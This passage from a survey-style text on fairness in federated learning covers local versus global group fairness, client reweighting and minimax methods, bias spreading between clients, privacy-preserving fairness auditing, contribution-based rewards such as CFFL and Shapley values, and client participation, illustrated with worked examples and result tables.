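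Which level matters depends on who is accountable for the decisions. Local fairness is the natural standard for a bank, which is accountable for its own customers and has no control over who applies elsewhere. A public agency that uses one model in all its regional offices can hardly defend a 32-point gap by pointing out that each office is fair.

### How much fairness is possible

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, work out when one level of fairness brings the other. They measure unfairness by mutual information, the number of bits that a decision reveals about a person's group. Global disparity is $I(A;D)$, which is zero exactly when demographic parity holds on the pooled data. Local disparity is $I(A;D\mid C)$, where $C$ is the client. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds at every client. A technique called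 partial information decomposition splits both quantities into parts that cannot be negative:

$$I(A;D) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(A;D \mid C) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

Unique disparity contributes to unfairness at both levels, as when a model favours men at every client. Redundant disparity is information about a person's group that the decision and the client's identity both carry. Masked disparity is visible only when an auditor considers the decision and the client together, as in the example of clients that favour opposite sexes.

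At the two banks, local disparity is zero, so the unique and masked parts are zero as well. The whole global disparity, about 0.08 bits, is redundant, and improving local fairness cannot remove it. Hamman and Dutta prove that perfect local fairness brings global fairness if and only if the redundant part is zero. The redundant part is zero when, for example, every client has the same mix of groups. An engineer can use these results to find out which kind of disparity a federation has before choosing a remedy.

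Hamman and Dutta also show how to calculate the best accuracy any method could reach under given fairness limits. The calculation fixes the number of people in each combination of client, group and true outcome, then finds the assignment of decisions that makes the fewest errors while keeping both disparities within the limits. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the true optimum, and clients need to supply only counts.

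Suppose that 80% of each group would repay at bank 1 and 40% of each group at bank 2. This gives the following ceilings.

| Requirement | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity within each bank | 100% |
| Demographic parity on the pooled data | 84% |
| Both | 80% |

Here, local parity requires no wrong decisions, while pooled parity requires 32 among the 200 applicants. To satisfy both, the banks must approve the same share of their applicants, which takes 40 wrong decisions. Hamman and Dutta saw the same pattern in their synthetic data: accuracy traded off mainly against global fairness when redundant disparity dominated, and mainly against local fairness when masked disparity dominated.

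The ceilings are optimistic because they assume a model could predict perfectly who will repay. For real census data, Hamman and Dutta therefore considered only decisions that could be derived from a model they had trained.

### Fairness terms in local training

The simplest method leaves the server's job unchanged. Each client receives the current model and measures the fairness gap $G_k(w)$ on its own data. It then trains to reduce

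$$F_k(w) + \beta\, G_k(w)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. The server averages the results as usual. Clients can also reweight their training examples before they start, so that group and outcome are no longer associated in the local data. Either way, information about people's groups stays with the client.

Hamman and Dutta tested a fairness term of this kind on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and sex is the sensitive attribute. They split the data between two clients in three ways and trained a small neural network with and without a demographic parity term. The table gives the disparities in bits, first without the term and then with it.

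| Division of the data | Local disparity | Global disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of men and women at both clients | 0.036 → 0.006 | 0.036 → 0.006 |
| One client mostly women, the other mostly men | 0.001 → 0.011 | 0.043 → 0.063 |
| High-earning men and low-earning women mostly at one client, the rest at the other | 0.176 → 0.094 | 0.032 → 0.042 |

The term worked well when the clients had similar populations. When one client had mostly women and the other mostly men, it increased both global and local disparity. The theory explains why the term could not remove global disparity, but not why local disparity also rose.

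### Reweighting clients by their fairness gaps

FairFed keeps the local methods and changes the average. Its usual criterion is equal opportunity. In each round:

1. Each client measures the current model's gap $F_k$ on its own data.
2. The clients and the server jointly compute the gap $F$ on the pooled data.
3. Each client calculates the distance $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$. A client with no qualified members of one group has no gap to measure, so it uses the distance between its own accuracy and the overall accuracy.
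4. The weights change according to

$$\omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k - \beta\Bigl(\Delta_k - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_j\Bigr)$$

5. The server rescales the weights to sum to one and averages the clients' models with them.

At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary FedAvg. At higher values, clients whose gap is close to the pooled gap gain weight. Ezzeldin and colleagues reason that these clients' local corrections will suit the whole population. But the rule can reduce the weight of the fairest client. Suppose three clients with equal weights have gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the pooled gap is 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the second client's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.43, and the third client's falls to 0.23.

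Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed on the Adult data with logistic regression and averaged the results over 20 runs. They varied how unevenly men and women were spread across the clients and reported each method's results at the settings that gave the smallest equal opportunity gap. These are the results for the most uneven split. A negative gap means women received the favourable prediction less often.

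| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.5% | −0.174 | −0.176 |
| Best of three local methods, with FedAvg | 83.1% | 0.052 | −0.107 |
| Reweighting from pooled statistics | 83.4% | −0.030 | −0.123 |
| FairFed with local reweighting | 83.0% | −0.017 | −0.116 |

FairFed almost closed the equal opportunity gap while lowering accuracy by half a percentage point, but the demographic parity gap stayed close to 12 points. When the clients had similar populations, FairFed no longer had an advantage, with an equal opportunity gap of 0.013 compared with 0.014 for the best local method.

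The gain was smaller on data that was naturally divided among clients. In a second test, the clients were the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, the task was again to predict income, and the groups were white and non-white people. FedAvg had an equal opportunity gap of −0.062. Local reweighting alone widened it slightly to −0.066, while FairFed narrowed it to −0.050. Accuracy was about 80% in each case.

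### Minimax over demographic groups

Papadaki and colleagues object to methods that push the gap between groups towards zero, because these methods can level down. They prefer to minimise the loss of the worst-served group:

$$\min_w \max_a L_a(w)$$

Here $L_a(w)$ is the average loss for members of group $a$ across all clients. This is the agnostic objective with people's groups in place of clients, and their algorithm, FedMinMax, adapts the same two-player game. The server keeps a weight $\mu_a$ for each group and runs each round as follows:

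1. The server sends out the model and the group weights.
2. Each client takes one training step on all its data, counting each example by its group's $\mu_a$ divided by that group's share of the federation's data. If a group supplies 10% of the data and has $\mu_a=0.3$, each of its examples counts three times.
3. Each client returns its model and its average loss for each group.
4. The server averages the models by dataset size, combines the losses by group, and raises the weights of groups with higher losses. It then adjusts the weights so that they sum to one.

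Every group's weight must stay above zero, so the objective still includes groups that are already doing well. If two groups have errors of 5% and 10%, raising the first to 10% would make them equal but would not improve the objective. Closing a gap without helping the worse-off group would not improve it either, so a model can satisfy the minimax criterion and fail all three of the criteria above.

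Because every client takes a single step using all its data, FedMinMax produces the same model as central training with the same settings. It works even when some clients have no members of a group, but it needs more communication than FedAvg. Papadaki and colleagues also assume that members of a group are statistically alike at every client. This assumption may not hold if, for example, one hospital receives the most serious cases from every group.

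In tests by Papadaki and colleagues with 40 clients, FedMinMax gave the worst-served group better results than FedAvg, q-FFL or the agnostic method. Keeping one weight per group across the whole federation also helped. When all clients had the same mix of groups, the worst group's loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.351 with FedMinMax, compared with 0.381 when each client had a separate weight for each group. However, the groups in that test were types of object in photographs rather than demographic groups. On the Adult data, the four groups combined sex with actual income. Comparing, for example, high-earning women with high-earning men is closer in spirit to equalised odds than to demographic parity.

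### Fairness under a change of population

A model that is fair on the training data may be unfair where people use it. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning*, address this by requiring fairness under many possible populations. Their method, AgnosticFair, gives each example $x_i$ a weight $\theta(x_i)$ that an imagined adversary controls. The adversary chooses weights that make the model's loss as large as possible, and the fairness requirement applies to the reweighted data:

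$$\Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)\,\theta(x_i)\,s_w(x_i)\Bigr| \le \tau$$

The group label $a_i$ is 0 or 1, and $\bar a$ is its average. The score $s_w(x_i)$ is how far example $x_i$ lies on the favourable side of the model's decision boundary. The expression measures whether one group tends to score higher than the other. It is a proxy for the demographic parity gap, which is hard to optimise because it counts yes-or-no decisions.

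In each round, the clients train on the reweighted examples with a penalty for breaking the fairness requirement. They return their models with summary figures that let the server evaluate the loss and the requirement under other weights. The server then finds the adversary's best new weights, averages the models, and sends the new weights and the averaged model back. To limit the adversary's choices, Du and colleagues build $\theta$ from 200 bell-shaped curves centred on training examples, and the adversary sets only the height of each curve.

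AgnosticFair was tested on the Adult data with two clients, one holding private-sector workers and the other everyone else. The training set had 80% of the private-sector workers and 20% of the others, and the test set had the rest, so the training and test populations were quite different. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Test accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 80.0% | 0.148 |
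| Mohri and colleagues' agnostic method | 77.7% | 0.115 |
| Ordinary fairness constraint | 75.3% | 0.085 |
| AgnosticFair | 76.3% | 0.020 |

The model trained with the ordinary fairness constraint was fair on the training data, but much of the gap between groups returned on the new population. AgnosticFair kept the gap small, at 0.021 for the type of worker in one client's data and 0.018 for the type in the other's.

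AgnosticFair was only slightly more accurate than a model that predicts a low income for everybody. Such a model would be right about 75% of the time on the Adult data, because about three-quarters of the people in it earn $50,000 or less, and it would have no gap between groups. When Du and colleagues divided the data at random, AgnosticFair had 77.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.030, while ordinary training had 81.3% and 0.149. AgnosticFair therefore lost most of ordinary training's accuracy advantage over the trivial model. The fairness guarantee that Du and colleagues describe for unknown data can cover only populations that the 200 curves can represent.

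### How bias spreads between clients

The methods above assume that unfairness comes from the data, but Chang and Shokri (2023) argue in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* that federated training can add to it by spreading bias from some clients to the rest. They treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients, each with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. They compared models that each client trained alone, a model trained centrally on the pooled data, and a FedAvg model. The table shows the average equalised odds gap on clients' own test data over five runs.

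| Task and groups | Alone | Pooled data | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

The paper emphasises income by sex, where joining the federation raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but widened the gap between the sexes by about a third. Joining made the model fairer on health coverage and employment. Even for income by sex, more than half of the increase in the gap also appeared when the model was trained on pooled data. The remaining increase of 0.021 is smaller than the pooled model's standard deviation of 0.030 between runs. The averages therefore give only weak support to the claim that federated training itself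 creates bias.

Chang and Shokri have better evidence that bias moves between clients. In each round of the income task, they removed one client's update from the average and measured how the other clients' gaps changed. Clients whose own models were more biased tended to widen the others' gaps, while clients with less biased models tended to narrow them, and the effect built up throughout training. They also found that clients with large gaps of their own gained most from joining, while those with small gaps lost. This second finding partly follows from how they define a client's gain, as its own model's gap minus the shared model's, because a client whose own gap is large by chance will seem to gain.

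Chang and Shokri traced the bias to 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters, those connecting the input for sex to the first layer. Biased clients made these parameters larger during local training, and averaging passed the increase on to the shared model. When Chang and Shokri shrank the parameters to a tenth of their size, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. This repair was possible because sex was an explicit input. If a model infers race from postcodes, there may be no small, separate set of parameters to shrink.

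A client can also spread bias on purpose. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) proves that under FairFed's weighting, an attacker who knows the pooled gap can keep nearly the maximum weight by matching its own gap to it. The paper instead proposes weighting each client in proportion to $\eta - |F_k|$, with $\eta$ slightly above one. If two clients have gaps of 0.22 and an attacker has 0.85, then at $\eta=1.01$ the attacker gets 9% of the weight instead of a third. Every client keeps some weight, but a more biased one always gets less. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, the rule cut a stealthy attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a control. It gave no protection when the honest clients' models were already unfair. On ordinary data without an attacker, no weighting rule was consistently best.

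### When the server cannot see sensitive attributes

All these methods require someone to know each person's group. The server usually doesn't know, and the law or commercial secrecy may prevent clients from telling it. The losses that FedMinMax's clients report would show the server which groups each client holds and how well the model performs for them. A participant can also infer properties of other clients' data from ordinary model updates alone, using attacks described in *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning* (Rafi, Noor and colleagues, 2023).

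FairFed uses secure aggregation, a protocol in which clients disguise their numbers so that the server can recover only the sum. With the two banks, the server would learn that 76 of 100 applicants in one group and 44 of 100 in the other were successful, but not either bank's figures. The protocol adds several exchanges to each round, and the clients still have to record people's groups. If the server published the totals, each bank could also subtract its own counts to obtain the other's.

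Adding random noise to the counts prevents this. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), each client counts favourable and unfavourable decisions for each group, adds noise, and encrypts the results in a form that the server can add up without decrypting. A set number of clients must then cooperate to decrypt the total. Noise makes the measured gap less precise, especially for small groups. Ali and colleagues derive a lower limit on the privacy loss $\varepsilon$, which bounds how much one person's record can affect what an observer sees:

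$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2}{\tau \times (\text{size of the smaller group})}$$

If the smaller group has 1,000 people, measuring the gap to within $\tau=0.05$ requires $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.04, which allows strong privacy protection. If it has 20 people, the minimum is 2, and one person's record could then make a result about seven times more likely. People in the smallest minorities therefore have to give up the most privacy to have the model's treatment of them checked.

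Ali and colleagues tested their system on intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, using a model that predicted death within 48 hours. The demographic parity gap between white and non-white patients fell from 0.231 with FedAvg to 0.031 with their system, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%. In a separate test with 50 participants, their system sent 2.3 times as much data per round as FedAvg.

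Other methods avoid collecting sensitive data. SFFL, which Trivedi and colleagues describe, reweights clients by the distance between their updates instead of using statistics about groups. This helps when clients have no group labels or aren't allowed to use them. But the distance is only a proxy, and checking whether the gap between groups has closed still requires labels from another source.

Encryption does not stop clients from reporting false values. The guarantees in *Fairis* depend on clients reporting their true fairness scores. Ali and colleagues' system requires a proof that each count lies between zero and the client's number of records, which excludes counts outside that range but not false counts within it. For example, a bank that had approved two applicants from group Y could still report eight.

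## Collaborative fairness: clients should be rewarded according to what they contribute

Performance fairness and group fairness assume that clients will join and share good data. Supporters of collaborative fairness doubt this when the clients are competitors. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) imagine several banks that want to train a model together to score the credit of small and medium-sized businesses. The largest bank has the most data, and it may refuse to join if every bank gets the same model, because its data would help smaller rivals take its customers.

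*How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example. Party A can reach 90% accuracy with its own data, party B can reach 80%, and party C has no data. C sends made-up updates, designed not to disturb the training, and receives the same final model as A and B. C is a free-rider, a client that benefits from a federation without contributing to it.

The argument for rewarding contribution is partly about what clients deserve and partly about how they will behave. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, give the example of clinical trials, whose data are slow and expensive to collect. A research group that paid for good data has a grievance if a competitor that spent nothing on data gets the same model, and it has less reason to pay next time. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous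 Agents*, support the second point by analyzing a game in which each party wants an accurate model at the lowest cost to itself. Without coordination, the parties may never reach a stable outcome, and even the best stable outcome can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation.

### Fairness as a correlation

Lyu, Xu and Wang reward clients with better models instead of money. Let $x_k$ be the accuracy that client $k$ reaches by training alone, which stands for its contribution, and let $y_k$ be the accuracy of the model it finally receives. Their measure of fairness is the Pearson correlation between the two:

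$$r = \frac{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)(y_k-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when rewards rise linearly with contributions, and negative when larger contributors tend to get worse models. Xu and Lyu illustrate it with three clients whose contributions are 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 rank the clients correctly and have a correlation of 0.91, while rewards of 2, 4 and 20 are also proportional to the contributions and have a correlation of 1.

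However, a correlation of 1 does not require proportional rewards. Rewards of 11, 12 and 20 would also score 1, although the first client gets 11 units of reward per unit of contribution and the third gets 2. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring how uniform the ratio of reward to contribution is across clients. The correlation also does not measure whether clients benefit. If three clients could reach 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy alone but received models with 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation would be perfect even though every client would have done better by staying out.

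### How CFFL grades the models

Lyu, Xu and Wang's method, Collaborative Fair Federated Learning or CFFL, gives each client a reputation and limits what it can download accordingly. Each round runs as follows:

1. Each client trains its own copy of the model and uploads either all its changes or only the largest tenth of them.
2. The server applies each client's changes separately and measures the accuracy $v_k$ of the result on a validation set, a collection of examples that it holds for testing.
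3. The server divides $v_k$ by the sum of all clients' accuracies to get a score $s_k$, and computes $c_k = \sinh(\alpha s_k)$ with $\alpha = 5$. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows faster than a straight line, so it widens the differences between clients.
4. The server averages $c_k$ with the client's previous reputation and rescales all the reputations to sum to one.
5. It removes any client whose reputation is below a threshold. When clients have different amounts of data, the threshold is a third of an equal share.
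6. It combines the remaining clients' changes and lets each client download only the largest of them. When dataset sizes $n_k$ differ, client $k$ may download the fraction

$$\frac{c_k}{\max_j c_j}\times\frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

Suppose three clients have validation accuracies of 90%, 80% and 10%, where 10% is what guessing achieves with ten digits. Their scores are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. If we ignore earlier rounds, sinh turns these into reputations of 0.56, 0.42 and 0.03. The server removes the third client because its reputation is below the threshold of 0.11.

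The penalty shrinks as the federation grows. With 20 clients the average score is 0.05, and sinh is nearly linear for values that small, so reputations end up nearly proportional to accuracy. The threshold also works less well when random guesses are often right. Lyu, Xu and Wang report that CFFL always removed a free-rider that uploaded random values, but they give no figures. On a task with two equally common answers, a free-rider's model would still be right half the time. If four honest clients scored 82% and the free-rider 50%, the free-rider's reputation would settle at about 0.12, so it would stay above the removal threshold of 0.067.

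Lyu, Xu and Wang tested CFFL on MNIST's handwritten digits and on the Adult census data. They divided 3,000 to 12,000 digits, or 4,000 to 12,000 census records, very unevenly among 5, 10 or 20 clients and trained for 30 rounds. In these 2020 results, clients uploaded a tenth of their changes. The accuracies for CFFL and FedAvg are the best that any client achieved, and the accuracy for training alone is for that same client.

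| Data and number of clients | CFFL correlation | Training alone | CFFL | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 | 0.998 | 90.3% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.986 | 90.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, 20 | 0.985 | 90.6% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Adult, 5 | 0.984 | 81.9% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Adult, 10 | 0.920 | 82.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| Adult, 20 | 0.806 | 82.1% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

CFFL matched rewards to contributions closely, but even its best-rewarded client got a worse model than FedAvg would have given it. A bank that cared only about its own accuracy would prefer FedAvg in all six settings, so CFFL makes sense only for a bank that also cares about staying ahead of its rivals.

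The table leaves out FedAvg's correlation because the measure is undefined when every client gets the same model. To obtain one anyway, Lyu, Xu and Wang had clients upload and download in turn, which produced slightly different models. The correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.60, but they mean little because the differences between the models were so small.

### Estimating contributions from reports and updates

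Clients can lie if a server asks them how much data they have and how good it is. CFFL's download formula has the same weakness because it uses dataset sizes that the server cannot check. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) notes that measuring a client's influence from its model updates remains an open problem.

CFFL's other ingredient, the validation set, has to represent all the clients' data, and a server may not have one. Xu and Lyu's method, RFFL, does without it by checking whether a client's update $\Delta w_k$ points in the same direction as the combined update $\Delta w$:

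$$r_k \leftarrow 0.95\, r_k + 0.05\,\cos(\Delta w_k, \Delta w)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The server uses these reputations to weight the clients' updates and to decide how much of the combined update each client may download. It permanently removes clients whose reputation falls below a third of an equal share.

Another method, called leave-one-out, measures how much worse the model gets without a given client. It can badly undervalue clients with similar data. If two hospitals hold the same records, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears to contribute nothing, even though the model would get worse if both left.

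### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in cooperative game theory, solves this problem by considering every possible group of clients. Let $U(S)$ be the performance of a model trained by the group $S$. For $m$ clients, the Shapley value of client $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \frac{U(S\cup\{k\})-U(S)}{\binom{m-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all clients. This is the average amount that client $k$ adds when the clients join one by one, taken over every order in which they could join.

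Suppose banks A and B have identical data on common kinds of fraud, while bank C has data on a rare kind. Performance is the number of percentage points by which a model beats guessing. A model trained on data from A, B or both scores 30. A model trained on C's data alone scores 6, but adding data from A, B or both raises the score to 42.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
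| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 36 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16 | 16 | 10 |

The values add up to 42, the performance of the full federation. Other measures divide the credit very differently. Based on standalone performance, A and B each contribute five times as much as C. Leave-one-out gives C 12 points and A and B zero.

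The Shapley value is appealing partly because it follows from simple principles. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) lists several for rewarding clients with models. For example, a client whose data never improve any group's model should get a worthless reward, and two clients that always bring the same improvement should get equally valuable rewards.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each of the $2^m-1$ non-empty groups of clients needs a trained model, so 3 clients require 7 models, 10 require 1,023 and 20 require more than a million. Shi and colleagues describe several shortcuts. To avoid retraining, the server can store the clients' updates and combine those of each group to approximate the model that group would have trained. It can also sample some of the possible orders at random. With 20 clients, 200 random orders need at most 4,000 tests.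 The server can reduce computation further by skipping rounds, or the rest of an order, once little improvement remains.

These shortcuts introduce errors. A model rebuilt from saved updates differs slightly from the one a smaller group would have trained, because each update started from a model that all the clients had helped to train. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) warn in *FedRandom* that contribution estimates also vary considerably with how the server combines updates. A client's reward could therefore change even if its data stayed the same.

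Even an exact Shapley value depends on the choice of $U$. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) used approximate Shapley values to measure what clients contributed to a model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and its demographic parity. No client was best on all three, and clients' contributions to one were largely independent of their contributions to the others. A client that adds little accuracy may still make the model fairer between groups, and a reward based on accuracy would not reflect this.

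The Shapley value is also harder to apply when the reward is a model. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the classical theory divides a limited reward among clients, whereas anyone can copy a model without limit. Giving bank C the full model would not make A's and B's models less accurate. The Shapley value alone therefore cannot determine how good each client's model should be.

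Some researchers use contribution scores to weight clients during training instead of rewarding them afterwards. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, recalculate the weights every round from each client's contribution, measured on a validation set. In tests on CIFAR-10 where 20% or 50% of clients had corrupted labels, their method reached the highest final accuracy of the methods compared. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) also uses the term "collaborative fairness" for such weights.

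### Payment over time

A federation that pays in money may have none to distribute until its model starts to earn. Han Yu and colleagues addressed this in their 2020 paper *A Fairness-Aware Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning*. They define a client's regret as the difference between what the federation owes it and what it has received so far, taking account of how long it has waited. They then set three criteria:

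- Contribution fairness: a client's payment should rise with its contribution.
- Regret distribution fairness: clients' regrets should differ as little as possible.
- Expectation fairness: clients' regrets should also stay as even as possible over time, while the federation gradually pays them.

For example, suppose a federation owes hospital A £60,000 and hospital B £40,000, and earns £50,000 a year for two years. Leaving waiting time aside, it can pay A £35,000 and B £15,000 in the first year, so that each has a regret of £25,000, and then pay each £25,000 in the second. It could instead pay A the whole £50,000 in the first year, then pay A £10,000 and B £40,000 in the second. Both hospitals would still be paid in full, but for a year B's regret would be £40,000 and A's £10,000, which violates expectation fairness.

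Equal regret favours large contributors early on. After the first payment in the example, A has received 58% of what it is owed and B only 38%. A small clinic that needs cash quickly might prefer each client to receive the same percentage.

The Federated Learning Incentivizer, a scheme by Han Yu and colleagues, divides each instalment among clients to increase their total benefit while reducing inequality in regret and waiting time. Clients that contributed more good data and have waited longer get a larger share of the next payment. The scheme still depends on a reliable estimate of what each client contributed.

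### Graded models in 2025

Newer methods give clients models of different quality while losing less accuracy than CFFL. *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) trains a "slimmable" neural network, which contains narrower networks that also work on their own. Accuracy falls gradually as the width decreases. In each local step, a client updates both the full network and a narrower one of random width. The server averages the results as usual. After training, it gives the full network to the largest contributor and narrower ones to the others, according to their contribution scores.

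Tastan and colleagues tested Aequa on six datasets, dividing each among clients in four ways, and used standalone accuracy as the contribution score. In one test on CIFAR-10, six clients each held 15% of the images and the other clients shared the remaining 10%. CGSV and IAFL are earlier methods that limit which updates a client receives. The accuracies are for the full model, and the FedAvg correlation was measured after each client had trained the shared model a little further on its own data.

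| Method | Accuracy of the full model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.0% | −0.37 |
| CGSV | 66.9% | 0.98 |
| IAFL | 89.5% | 0.99 |
| Aequa | 90.7% | 1.00 |

Aequa's correlation ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across all 24 settings and was never lower than any other method's. Aequa had the highest accuracy in 17 settings, and FedAvg had the highest in the other 7. The largest contributor therefore no longer has to accept a much worse model to stay ahead of its rivals.

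The high correlations should be read with some caution, because in one of the four divisions every client had the same number of examples of each class, and differences in standalone accuracy must have been largely chance. Aequa still had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 there, so it reproduced those chance differences in the rewards. It is also demanding to use in practice. Because every client trains the full network and could keep a copy, Tastan and colleagues assume that training takes place in a secure area of each client's processor that the client cannot inspect.

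Contribution-based methods have done less well on real medical data. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, FedAKD, with several others, including FedSAC, which gives clients parts of the network according to their standalone results. The task was to predict pancreatic cancer early from the records of 259,480 patients, with each US state as a client.

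| Method | Correlation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | – | 70.4% |
| FedAvg | −0.13 | 70.1% |
| CFFL | 0.53 | 69.6% |
| CGSV | 0.46 | 69.3% |
| FedSAC | 0.71 | 68.3% |
| FedAKD | 0.78 | 71.2% |

The average client would have been slightly better off training alone than with CFFL, CGSV or FedSAC. The contribution scores from CFFL and CGSV were also poor, tracking clients' standalone accuracy less closely than dataset size did.

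FedAKD has each client keep its own model and does not score contributions. The client's model learns partly by imitating the shared model, and the client then improves the shared model using only the examples that its own model classifies correctly. Yu, Lin and colleagues found that these examples were similar across states, while the misclassified ones varied much more. But a client's misclassified examples may include its most unusual patients, so leaving them out could make the shared model worse for similar patients.

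### The objection that it protects the system

Taik and colleagues argue that collaborative fairness protects the federation from its clients instead of protecting vulnerable people. They first object that the methods can mistake unusual data for a low contribution. A clinic that serves a minority population may send updates that point away from the majority's, and RFFL would then lower its reputation even if its data were accurate and badly needed. Bank C in the example above has the same problem under any measure based on standalone performance.

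Some supporters accept this consequence. *How to Democratise and Protect AI* acknowledges that a party with low credibility may be honest but have little data, or data very unlike the majority's. Lyu, Li and colleagues still consider it reasonable for the others to rate such a party low or even isolate it. *Federated Inference* (2026) studies clients that combine their models' predictions instead of training together. When these clients had very different mixes of classes, rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with the group could match the models' accuracy less well than equal shares did.

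Taik and colleagues' second objection is that the penalty can fall on people who had no say in what the client contributed. If a hospital contributes little and gets a worse model, its patients may receive worse diagnoses. The hospital may also have contributed little because it lacked money. This objection is strongest for CFFL and Aequa, which deliberately withhold a better model that already exists and would take almost no extra resources to share.

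The third complaint is that stopping free-riders is a matter of robustness, or protection against clients that cheat or attack the system. Taik and colleagues think the label matters because robustness researchers often recognise that a system can wrongly flag an honest client, and provide ways to correct this. Collaborative fairness methods, by contrast, tend to treat exclusion as just. For instance, RFFL never readmits a client it has removed.

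Taik and colleagues are right that honest clients need protection from mistaken exclusion, but free-riding is a fairness problem as well as a robustness problem. In the example of parties A, B and C, the free-rider C designs its updates to do no damage, so a defence that protected only the model's accuracy would not need to remove it. A and B can still object that C benefits from their contributions without making any of its own.

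### Incentives without worse models

The best reply to the second complaint is that a hospital with little data may lose even more without rewards for contribution. Joining is voluntary, and if the largest hospitals stay away, the small one may have to train alone and get an even worse model. It is hard to tell from the research so far how often this happens. Taik and colleagues found 26 papers on collaborative fairness published up to 2024, and only one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

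In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed a "rich get richer" effect in existing methods, which over time discourages clients with fewer resources from taking part. Their method first estimates clients' contributions and rewards them accordingly, then gradually moves towards equal rewards.

Paying clients according to their contributions is a more complete solution because every client can still receive the best model, so no patient gets a worse diagnosis because of a hospital's low score. Procaccia and colleagues' scheme pays each party exactly what its data cost to provide, and no party can gain by misreporting its circumstances. But large banks that fear losing customers might still refuse to take part, because smaller rivals would get the same model even if the banks' costs were covered.

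Someone also has to provide the money. Lin and colleagues note that it is often unclear who should pay or what a model update is worth, and that clients may have to wait until training ends to find out what they will get. *Adaptive incentive for cross-silo federated learning* (2023) suggests that the clients pay each other. If $d_k$ is the share of its own data that client $k$ uses for training, the client receives

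$$\gamma\sum_{j}(d_k-d_j)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the payments and a negative result means that the client pays. The payments always add up to zero, so the federation needs no outside money. Because $d_k$ is a share and not an amount, the rule also takes account of what each client has to give. In a federation of two, a clinic that used all of its 100 records would receive money from a hospital that used half of its 6,000, even though the hospital's 3,000 records would probably improve the model far more.

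## Participation fairness: every client should have a chance to take part in training

A client that the server never chooses cannot contribute to the model, so it gets nothing in a federation that rewards contributions. Supporters of participation fairness therefore start with how the server chooses clients. If the server sets a minimum transmission speed, a phone with a consistently poor connection may never take part. Its owner may then get a poorly suited model and no reward, and people in that position tend to leave, as Shi and colleagues point out. Excluding these phones can also harm the model, because they may hold examples it has not yet learned from.

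Exclusion can be unintentional when some clients are available less often than others. Mohri and colleagues imagine technical users owning 70% of expensive phones and 5% of cheap ones. Suppose a federation has 200 expensive phones, each available in 80% of rounds, and 800 cheap phones, each available in 20%. Technical users own 18% of all the phones. But a typical round has 160 phones of each kind available, so a server that picks at random among them gives half the places to expensive phones. Technical users then fill 37.5% of the training places, about twice their share of the phones.

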